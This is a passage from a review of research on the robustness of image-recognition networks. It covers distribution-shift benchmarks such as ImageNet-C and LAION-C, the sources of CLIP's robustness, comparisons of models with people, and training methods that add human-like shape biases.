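In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which they made by applying each kind of damage to copies of ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. A network trained only on clean photographs must then name the objects in the damaged ones. The test measures generalisation only if the training images don't contain the same damage. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues found that some popular ways of altering training images raised ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled the damage in the benchmark.

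Other benchmarks use pictures that nobody has damaged:

- ImageNetV2 has new photographs, collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's own.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds.

Networks that do better on ordinary ImageNet photographs usually do better on all of these too. A high score on sketches may therefore only mean that a network is good at recognising objects in general. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that removes this effect. They took many networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a network's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the ordinary ones. The "effective robustness" of another model is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

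ρ = a_new − β(a_ordinary)

where a_new and a_ordinary are the model's two accuracies. Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, so we would expect 63 per cent from one that scores 75 on ImageNet. If a new model scores 75 and 69, its effective robustness is 6 points. People do equally well on both sets, so a model can beat the prediction and still be less robust than a person.

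### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2 and had high effective robustness on several other benchmarks. It learned from 400 million captioned images by making each image's features similar to its own caption's and different from other captions'. To classify an image, researchers write a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a zebra", and choose the one whose features are closest to the image's.

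CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of image, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the method of contrasting matched and mismatched image-caption pairs. Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images alone. Training a network on a random subset of a collection lowers its accuracy on every test, but doesn't change the relation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on shifted ones.

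To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained the same kind of network on these images twice, once with this text and once with the usual labels. The network trained with text stayed close to the curve for ordinary ImageNet networks, so the text had not made it more robust.

This experiment could have missed a benefit of training with text. The network trained with text got only 31.5 per cent right on ImageNet and 2.7 per cent on sketches, so a benefit would be hard to detect. Also, 94 per cent of the texts contained the name of the category, which made them similar to labels.

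In the reverse comparison, Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned images from Flickr, searched the captions for category names, and threw away the rest of the text. A network trained on these images with the category names as labels performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method. The researchers conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use such images without paying people to label them.

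"More diverse" is a rather vague explanation. It evidently matters which pictures the collection contains, and adding another source does not always help. Thao Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model trained on a mixture of two sources had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

CLIP's training data might simply have contained pictures like those in the benchmarks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that other researchers use to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION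 recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35 per cent of those without a similar picture there.

Duplicated sketches might also be easier to recognise for other reasons, so the researchers removed pictures similar to the test sketches and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using another CLIP model's features to measure similarity. They then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that, so that CLIP's training data was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's was. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on half of LAION, with and without these deletions.

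| Training images | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 62.1% | 48.6% | 72.6% | 44.8% |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Both, without close matches to the sketches | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Both, without close matches to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

When 8.3 million of CLIP's 201 million training pictures were removed because they closely matched the test sketches, its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14 per cent on sketches. The close matches therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

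The first two rows also show a weakness of effective robustness as a measure. Adding ImageNet's photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet by more than six points and lowered it slightly on ObjectNet. The model's effective robustness on ObjectNet therefore fell, although it recognised the objects there almost as well as before.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches from the training set but left other drawings in it. If the test included a sketch of a dog, for example, the training set still had sketches of cats and many other things. CLIP could have learned from them what drawings look like and combined this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Testing that would require removing every drawing, which is difficult because someone has to decide whether a tattoo or a doodle on a mug in an ordinary photograph counts.

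Several of the same researchers attempted this in a 2024 sequel, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted LAION into natural photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP models on sets that contained only one of the two. A significant part of CLIP's performance on renditions depended on training on renditions. The two studies are compatible, because CLIP may need many pictures in the same style as a test image without needing one that closely resembles it.

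### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Noise, blur and bad weather are common in web images, so ImageNet-C is no longer a test of unfamiliar input for a model that has trained on them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that such a model was unlikely to have seen:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a different photograph of about the same average colour.
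- Glitch shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colours apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid lighter and darker.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, which gave about 131,000 pictures.

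Three kinds of evidence support the view that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. Examples of the kinds of distortion in ImageNet-C were easy to find in LAION. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

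This evidence makes it unlikely that models had seen many pictures with these distortions, especially at the greater strengths, but it does not show that the distortions are absent from the web. A low score can mean that little of the object is left to see, and the distance between two collections does not show which rare pictures they contain. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist, and the researchers' glitch effect was inspired by a program that anyone can download.

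### How people and models scored

Li and colleagues tested 58 models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the pictures. In a laboratory, 19 people gave a total of 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The two models with the highest totals in the table, EVA-G and EVA-02, are large vision transformers trained partly to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

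| | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51% | 58% | 49% | 54% | 43% | 28% |
| Vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 54% | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Glitch | 71% | 79% | 71% | 78% | 65% | 21% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53% | 63% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 23% |
| Geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% | 76% | 54% | 21% |
| Stickers | 29% | 36% | 53% | 41% | 37% | 7% |
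| All six | 47% | 55% | 68% | 67% | 54% | 20% |

The researchers call this a "paradigm shift", because a few years earlier people had been far ahead of every model on distorted pictures. Most of the models' lead comes from three of the six distortions, on which EVA-G averaged 77 per cent and the average person 39. On the other three, which were mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA-G averaged 58 per cent and the average person 55. When the vertical lines were strongest, people still did better than all the models.

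Models lead on three distortions, two of which hide most of the object. At the lowest strength, the shapes cover 62 per cent of it and the stickers 66 per cent, and at the highest strength both cover more than 90 per cent. A viewer may then do best by guessing from the background, since water suggests a boat or a fish. Li and colleagues suspect that some models did this. Guessing this way would have worked well because the photographs came from ImageNet and most of the leading models had trained on other ImageNet photographs, so the backgrounds were of a familiar kind even though the distortions were new.

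The checkerboard is different because it hides none of the image at lower strengths. People probably struggle with the glaring contrast between neighbouring squares. A network receives exact pixel values, so it may be able to use small differences within a nearly black square that are hard to see on a screen.

### Was it a fair comparison?

Li and colleagues let people view each picture for 2.5 seconds, as a compromise between giving them time to think and keeping the experiment short. In the experiments with cat shapes and elephant textures, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. While 2.5 seconds is ample for an ordinary photograph, someone trying to find an animal behind 400 stickers might well benefit from ten.

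People also had some advantages. They saw 300 pictures with the same distortion, so they could get used to it, while the models could not learn during the test. People also earned a bonus for each block of 60 pictures in which they got more than 90 per cent right, although probably few earned it on distortions like these.

The "best person" total of 55 per cent in the table combines the top scorers on each distortion, because each participant saw only two of them. Only about six people saw any one distortion, while the best model was picked from dozens. The averages are therefore more reliable than the comparison between the best person and the best model, and they still favour the leading models.

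The same results weaken the case that web-scale data was responsible, because one model reached the human average on LAION-C without it. That model, a vision transformer of the "base" size, had trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million labelled images, with heavy alteration of the pictures during training. It scored 47 per cent, the same as the human average. Another base-size transformer, trained on LAION's captioned images, scored 36 per cent. The second model divided each picture into larger patches and may have lost some detail as a result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

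Models that did well on the older benchmark, ImageNet-C, also tended to do well on LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so they put about 83 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. If high scores on ImageNet-C had come only from seeing its types of image corruption in training, the order should have changed more.

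### What training on the distortions did

Li and colleagues also tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the object. They took a large transformer trained on LAION and ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 57 to 88 per cent, well above any person's. On the strongest vertical lines, its accuracy rose from 19 to 90 per cent. Its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, falling from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent.

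So most of the pictures contained information that neither people nor the original model had been able to use. The researchers suspect that the retrained model relied on cues that people don't use, and they don't recommend this kind of training for making models robust. The result shows that a shift quickly stops being a challenge once it is in the training data.

The models' errors on LAION-C differed from people's, with an error consistency of at most about 0.45. The researchers take this as a sign that models recognise the pictures differently. But only one person saw each picture, so the experiment could not measure how much two people would agree, and people may agree less when pictures are this hard.

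### Ordering distortions by their difficulty for people

A distortion's strength setting doesn't show how difficult it is for people, because the middle level of blur may be easy and the middle level of noise almost impossible. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) put 65 combinations of distortion and strength on a single scale of human difficulty, using an existing set of answers from four people for each combination.

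They first turned each accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a fall from 99 to 95 per cent counts for more than a fall from 59 to 55. The score is then

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d is people's average log-odds on the distorted pictures, l_u is their average on undistorted ones, and s_u is the standard deviation of the latter. Suppose people typically get 95 per cent right on clean pictures and 75 per cent on blurred ones, and s_u is 0.5. The log-odds are 2.9 and 1.1, so Δ is about −3.7.

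The scores fell into four groups. In the easiest, people did about as well as on clean pictures. In the hardest, they were only guessing, and their errors had little in common. Xu and colleagues call the two groups in between "near" and "far" out of distribution, relative to ordinary human vision rather than a training set.

On the near distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clean pictures. On the far distortions, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero. Models trained with captions, such as CLIP, were among the closest to people on both kinds of distortion. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. Most of these models are older than the leading ones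 on LAION-C, so this gap may have narrowed since.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should leave out conditions in which people can only guess. LAION-C's average includes some of these, because its designers set the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard transformer would be at chance. A model that recognises something in a picture where people see nothing has a useful ability that people lack. But success on such pictures is a poor measure of whether the model has the human ability to recognise an object through moderate damage. EVA-G and the average person were much closer when the damage was moderate.

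### Objects in unusual poses

Turning an object over tests recognition without hiding the object or corrupting the image. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people and networks both did very well on upright objects. On unusual poses, people did substantially better than all the models except Google's Gemini, which was exceptionally robust. Gemini's result suggests the best models of late 2026 may no longer have this weakness, although it is unclear whether Gemini generalised or simply trained on more such pictures.

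When the researchers shortened the viewing time, people became about as unreliable as the networks but made different mistakes. People's robustness to unusual poses therefore seems to depend on further processing after the first glance. In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur found that the time people take to recognise an everyday object grows in proportion to its angle from upright, whereas a standard image network spends the same time on every picture. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) suggests that people may use feedback connections in the brain to process a difficult picture for longer.

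According to the same study, more data is not an easy remedy. A program can rotate a flat photograph of a chair, but the rotated image still won't show the underside of the seat. Someone would have to collect a very large number of photographs of objects in odd positions, and even that collection would be small compared with the 300 million images used to train one of the best networks of the time.

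Networks learn something about orientation without being trained to. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, examined 31 trained networks and found that views of an object in similar poses tended to have similar features. A network with 21 million parameters did better on real photographs than one with 1.1 billion, so size was not decisive. However, the benchmark measures only whether features reflect an object's pose, and a network could represent pose well and still not recognise the object.

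Vision-language models also have trouble working out how a viewpoint has changed. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested people and models on judging how a camera had moved between two photographs of the same scene. People did better when the camera had turned further, apparently because they used the layout of the whole scene. The models often did worse than guessing. SIFT, a hand-designed method for matching small details that is more than twenty years old, beat every model on both sets of scenes. As with random-dot films, an older program with the right assumptions built in beat models trained on far more data.

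### Easy questions, every time

Most benchmarks give a model credit for each correct answer, even if it would get the same question wrong on another attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related versions, to measure consistency on simple tasks. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

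The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt. A stricter score counts a group only if the model answers all four versions correctly every time. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on that score, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. They reached 100 per cent on a score that allowed errors on some attempts, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

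Even so, 86 per cent is higher than it would be if the errors were scattered at random. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, would get eight answers in a row right only 78 per cent of the time, and eight answers would be just two attempts at each version. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, which a model gets wrong repeatedly but not always.

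Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of errors, and miscounted objects 23 per cent. Only 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, so models were about twice as likely to answer a question wrongly if it had one. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. People get better at recognising objects in unusual poses when they can look for longer, but a model's extra reasoning is mostly in words and may not recover a detail it missed in the picture.

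Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they favoured failures that would look absurd, so these scores should not be read as error rates in everyday use. People would also make some mistakes if they had to answer hundreds of easy questions repeatedly, because attention lapses, but a person who miscounts four mugs can usually see the mistake by looking again.

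Counting was also the clearest weakness in HumanSightBench. Su and colleagues included only questions that three people had each solved independently. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 83 per cent of the questions about fine differences correctly at least once in three attempts, but no more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions. Because both benchmarks favour questions that models get wrong, they can't show how often models miscount ordinary scenes, but both found that models that do very well at most other things are weak at counting.

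### Why high averages and odd failures go together

Broad training data makes models robust to many shifts by including examples of them. CLIP handles drawings largely because it trained on drawings, and noise and blur are common in web images. LAION-C is evidence that exposure doesn't explain all of this robustness, because the best models matched people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines that they had probably seen rarely, if at all. A model that has learned to recognise a dog in photographs, cartoons and blurred snapshots has had to use several cues, and some of them may still work under an unfamiliar distortion.

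The remaining failures mostly involve how many things there are, where they are, and how they would look from elsewhere. Captions do little to teach a model these things. For example, "coffee mugs on a table" fits a picture of four mugs as well as a picture of five, so a model that only recognises mugs can match the caption as well as one that also counts them. Photographers also tend to show things the right way up, so a model can rely on objects being upright. Adding more images of the same kind would leave these gaps in the training data.

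An average can hide a large gap between a model and people on one kind of picture. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent right on nine kinds of picture and 50 per cent on a tenth, while people get 93 per cent right on all ten. The model's average is 93.2 per cent, slightly above theirs. Whether the model is more robust than people depends on how often the tenth kind turns up, which a benchmark that weights every kind equally doesn't measure.

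## Can changes to training supply a missing bias?

More photographs of the usual kind won't teach a network to use outlines or layout if it can already do well without them. Researchers have therefore tried to supply a bias towards such features, as Geirhos and colleagues did with stylised images. Some have degraded or simplified the training images, some have built a model of an animal's early vision into the network, and others have trained networks on people's judgments.

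### A diet that begins with poor sight

Newborns have an acuity of about 20/600, which means they see at 20 feet the detail that an adult with normal sight sees at 600 feet. They also see colours and faint contrasts poorly. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity develop from birth to age 25. They then degraded a network's training images to match vision at successive ages, a schedule they call a developmental visual diet. Each pass through the images represents one, two or four months of life.

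To imitate poor acuity, their program blurs a picture by

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the acuity written as a fraction. A picture 224 pixels wide gets a blur of about 9 pixels at birth and 0.3 pixels at 20/20. For colour, the program mixes each picture with a grey copy and increases the share of colour with age.

For contrast, it splits the picture into waves of light and dark, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels across. It deletes every wave weaker than

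T = Pβ(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the strength of the picture's strongest wave, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the constants β and λ. With β at 0.0001 and C near 0, a picture loses every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. By adulthood C is 1 and the picture loses nothing.

The control was a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.5 million photographs with the same standard alterations, which already included some blur. All the test images were sharp. The control had a shape bias of 0.34 and recognised 63.0 per cent of ordinary test photographs. The mildest of three training diets raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. An intermediate diet raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The strongest raised shape bias to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old.

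The researchers chose these diets from 48 combinations of settings, partly for their shape bias, so the high scores partly result from tuning. However, they tuned on a smaller set of photographs, and shape bias rose in every case when they used the same settings for larger sets and eight other network designs.

### Contrast and order

Earlier researchers had mostly imitated infant vision with blur alone. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, poor acuity alone raised the shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, while poor contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73 and all three limits together raised it to 0.85. Poor contrast sensitivity probably has the larger effect because it removes weak waves, which carry much of an object's texture, and keeps the strong, broad waves produced by its overall form. Blur removes fine waves whether they are strong or weak, and leaves faint texture at broader scales.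 These figures come from one training run per condition, but the gap between the contrast and acuity results is large.

The order of the images matters too. When Lu and colleagues presented the same degradations in random order, the network developed a lower shape bias than when vision improved with age. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also found that a staged order worked better, and that training on the early, limited stages alone was not enough.

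In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) used a simpler schedule, in which the blur halves every few passes through the training data and ends after the first fifth of training. This reduced errors on damaged images by up to 8.3 per cent on one benchmark and 4.4 per cent on another, but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. The result seems to contradict earlier work by Alessandro Achille and colleagues, who found that blur at the start of training does a network lasting harm. Raj and colleagues accept that early blur harms accuracy on clean images, but argue that the gain in robustness is worth more.

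Their experiment is weaker evidence that order matters. They kept mixing in some blurred images to stop the network from forgetting what it had learned from them. By their formula, a fifth of the images in the last stage were still blurred, so the gain may come partly from continued training on blurred images.

### What the diet improved

Lu and colleagues tested the intermediate diet on 16 kinds of image damage, including noise, rain and compression. When the damage was severe, the diet roughly doubled accuracy under noise, blur and bad weather, and tripled or quadrupled it for defects such as missing pixels. The gain on blur is expected because the diet contains blur. The gains on noise and rain are more interesting because the diet includes neither. However, a network that has learned to manage without weak waves may also be less disturbed when noise alters them.

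The researchers also tested adversarial changes, small alterations calculated to make a network err. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, the diet raised accuracy from 11 to 39 per cent. But that attack changed each pixel by at most a thousandth of the range from black to white, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Networks trained directly on adversarial images resisted such attacks well, but did worse than diet-trained networks on random noise and took 4.6 times as long to train.

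Another test hides the shape of an object, such as a cat or a teapot, in the layout of a scene. The ordinary network identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of pictures, and a network trained on the strongest diet identified it in 36.2 per cent. A network trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3 per cent despite its high shape bias, which supports Doshi and colleagues' finding that ignoring texture doesn't teach a network how parts fit together.

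Lu and colleagues add that the diet outperformed large vision-language models such as GPT-4o, which scored 15.2 per cent. That comparison is less convincing because the instruction they print asks the models to choose one of 1,000 ImageNet labels and doesn't mention a hidden shape. A model that named the scene had therefore followed the instruction.

### Children who gained sight late

Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they see almost no patterns until surgery. In 2001, Richard Le Grand and colleagues reported that years later, such children still had trouble telling faces apart by the spacing of the features, although they could distinguish the features themselves. In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that newborns' blurred vision helps the brain learn to combine information over large areas. A child who has the operation late begins with sharper sight than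 a newborn, so misses this stage. When Vogelsang's team trained networks on blurred faces before sharp ones, the networks recognised faces better and developed filters that covered larger areas.

Colour may work in a similar way. Marin Vogelsang and colleagues reported in 2024 that children who had gained sight late were much worse at recognising pictures when the colour was removed, while other children did almost as well. Newborns see little colour, so they may have to learn to recognise things without it.

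These children also missed all patterned vision for months or years, so their difficulties alone don't show how much the missing blur matters. A network can be trained without the blurred stage while everything else stays the same. The network results therefore make the explanation plausible, but a network may benefit from blur for reasons that don't apply to a brain.

### Blurring only the test

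In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images without changing the training. Their low-pass filter removed fine detail and kept broad patterns. They applied it to the images in a standard comparison of models with people, which includes cue-conflict images, silhouettes and various distortions. Their main model was a large version of CLIP.

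| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, original test images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Other researchers had turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier and suggested that its human-like scores came from learning to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking CLIP's input to the same size gave it a higher error consistency than Imagen's, so shrinking can produce such scores without generative training. They did not run Imagen on larger images, so its training may still contribute.

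People in this comparison saw each image for a fifth of a second. At such short exposures, the eye and the first stages of the visual system pass on little fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues used a published measurement of human contrast sensitivity as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. The best filter found by an optimisation program also kept mainly the broad patterns. Part of the reported gap between people and models therefore came from a difference in how much fine detail reached them, rather than in how they interpreted it.

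Blurring the images lowered CLIP's accuracy by six points. It also makes the shape bias harder to interpret, because blurring a picture of a cat with elephant skin removes some of the skin texture. The score shows how the model behaves without the texture, but it is weak evidence of whether the model prefers shape or texture when both are clear.

Wolff and colleagues suggest that networks may not need retraining on blurred images to behave more like people. They may be right about agreement with people at short exposures. But blur doesn't explain the results of the developmental diet, which were obtained on sharp test images and came mostly from contrast. The diet also made networks more accurate on damaged images, whereas blurring the test images made CLIP less accurate.

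### Line drawings first

A line drawing has no colour or surface texture. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) used a program to turn labelled photographs from ten categories into line drawings. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, to classify the drawings and then trained it on the original photographs.

The network trained on drawings and then photographs recognised 73.6 per cent of new photographs, compared with 68.8 per cent for a network trained only on photographs. On drawings, it scored 29.5 per cent against 16.7. It had scored 62.6 per cent on drawings before it was trained on photographs, so it had forgotten much of what it learned in the first stage. It also chose shape over texture more often on cue-conflict images. When trained on drawings first, a network matched the accuracy of the photograph-only network with 70 per cent of the photographs.

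To test whether the extra round of training would have helped whatever the pictures looked like, Li and colleagues replaced the drawings with versions of the photographs in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso. These also helped, but less, so the drawings contributed something beyond extra training and variety. On ImageNet, with a different network, the gain was only about one percentage point, from 67.9 to 68.8 per cent. The method may help most when labelled photographs are scarce.

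The drawings also contain more knowledge than the photographs. The drawing program learned from human drawings, depth estimates, and a CLIP-based measure of whether a drawing still showed the same thing as the photograph. Artists and earlier networks therefore influenced which lines it drew.

A network can also learn such a bias from another network. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes passing on a bias towards edges by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, and reports a high shape bias in the imitating network.

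### Building in the first stages of vision

In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues built a bias into the network itself. Their VOneNet begins with a model of primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, with settings based on recordings from neurons. Random noise makes the filters' responses vary as those of real neurons do. Training can't change these filters, but they feed into an ordinary network that learns from labelled photographs. VOneNets resisted adversarial changes and common kinds of damage to images better than the same networks without the V1 stage.

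In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a model of the retina and of the relay station between the eye and the cortex in front of a CNN. One step subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from the brightness of each point, then divides the result by that average. A spot of brightness 60 on a background of 50 gives 0.2, and so does the same spot in half the light, at 30 on 25. A later filter compares the centre of each small area with its surroundings, which makes edges and spots stand out.

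The researchers trained each version four times on small photographs. The table shows accuracy relative to the same network without a fixed stage.

| Fixed stage | Damaged images, ResNet-18 | Damaged images, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | +10% | +3% |
| Retina only | +13% | +14% |
| Retina and V1 | +18% | +21% |

These are relative gains, so a network that got 25 of 100 damaged pictures right would get about 30 right with both stages. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 3 to 4 per cent, also in relative terms. The gains also depend on the network that follows the two stages. With both stages, ResNet-18 did worst on blur, while VGG-16 did best on it.

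The details of the filters also matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that the V1 stage helps only if its responses match those of real neurons. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine stripes makes a VOneNet more robust to blur but less robust to adversarial changes. Other researchers have responded by combining several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of image damage.

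As with the motion-energy filters from 1998, keeping the weights fixed prevents training from reducing robustness to gain a little accuracy on clean images. But measurements of V1 can also supply the bias as training data, instead of determining a fixed first stage. The same survey describes a network trained simultaneously on ImageNet and recordings from macaque V1, which learned to predict both the labels and the neurons' responses.

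### Which picture is the odd one out?

The most direct way to obtain a human bias is to collect people's judgments. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models classified images more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people's choices.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models these judgments in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). They started with 4.7 million choices that about 12,000 people had made among pictures of 1,854 objects. The choices covered very few pictures, and models trained directly on them usually became worse at learning new categories.

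They therefore used a teacher, a large version of the caption-trained model SigLIP. They left the model itself unchanged and fitted a simple transformation of its features, so that its choices, and its uncertainty about them, resembled people's. If s_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that these two belong together and k is the odd one out is

exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

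With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The adjusted teacher computed such probabilities for ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and other models were trained to match them while keeping their weights close to their original values.

The control used the same procedure with a teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices. The table shows how often one model, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, made the same choice as most people in a new test with 473 participants.

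| | Three different categories | Three pictures from one category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| After an unadjusted teacher | 56% | 57% | 92% |
| After a teacher adjusted to people | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| One person compared with the majority | 62% | 66% | 89% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy. The human choices helped most with broad comparisons, such as whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fern. The original model had placed lizards near some plants because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and the training moved them closer to other animals.

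Training with the adjusted teacher also improved generalisation. Given one labelled example of each category, the models did better in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. They also did better at recognising types within a category that were not among the labelled examples, such as other breeds of dog. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

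However, the control shows that most of the gain in learning from few examples came from copying a strong teacher. Adjusting the teacher to match human choices added a small gain in 80 of 110 comparisons. Results for damaged images and artistic renditions were mixed, with slight losses for SigLIP models. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on these tests or got worse. Human judgments made the models much more human-like, but improved generalisation only slightly more than copying the unadjusted teacher did.

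Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments ignore context and may differ between cultures. The judgments also reflect what adults know. For example, adults group a lizard with a fish partly because they have been taught biology, so this method mostly supplies learned human knowledge rather than anything like a newborn's perceptual prior.

### Where did the bias come from?

For an ideal Bayesian, data can completely replace a prior, in the sense that a bias has the same effect whichever of the two it comes from. In the earlier example, a learner that favoured texture by 100 to 1 came to favour shape by 3.6 to 1 after seeing two striped leopards. A learner built to favour shape by 3.6 to 1 from the start would classify the next striped leopard in exactly the same way. This is true even if someone made the striped leopards to train the learner.

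But someone then has to know that shape is the better cue. For the developmental diet, researchers took that knowledge from studies of infants and wrote it into a program that alters the training data. VOneNet's designers took their knowledge from recordings of neurons and built it into the architecture. The low-pass filter needed no training, only a suitable amount of blur. The line drawings and odd-one-out choices are data, but artists and ordinary adults produced them using their own vision. None of these results shows that ordinary photographs contain enough information to replace the missing bias.

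The methods differ in how far their effects go beyond what the designers put in. The diet consists of three growth curves and a few constants, yet it improved performance on noise, rain and hidden shapes. It is so short that it could easily fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck. The odd-one-out method needed millions of human choices, and they mainly affected the kind of judgment they recorded.

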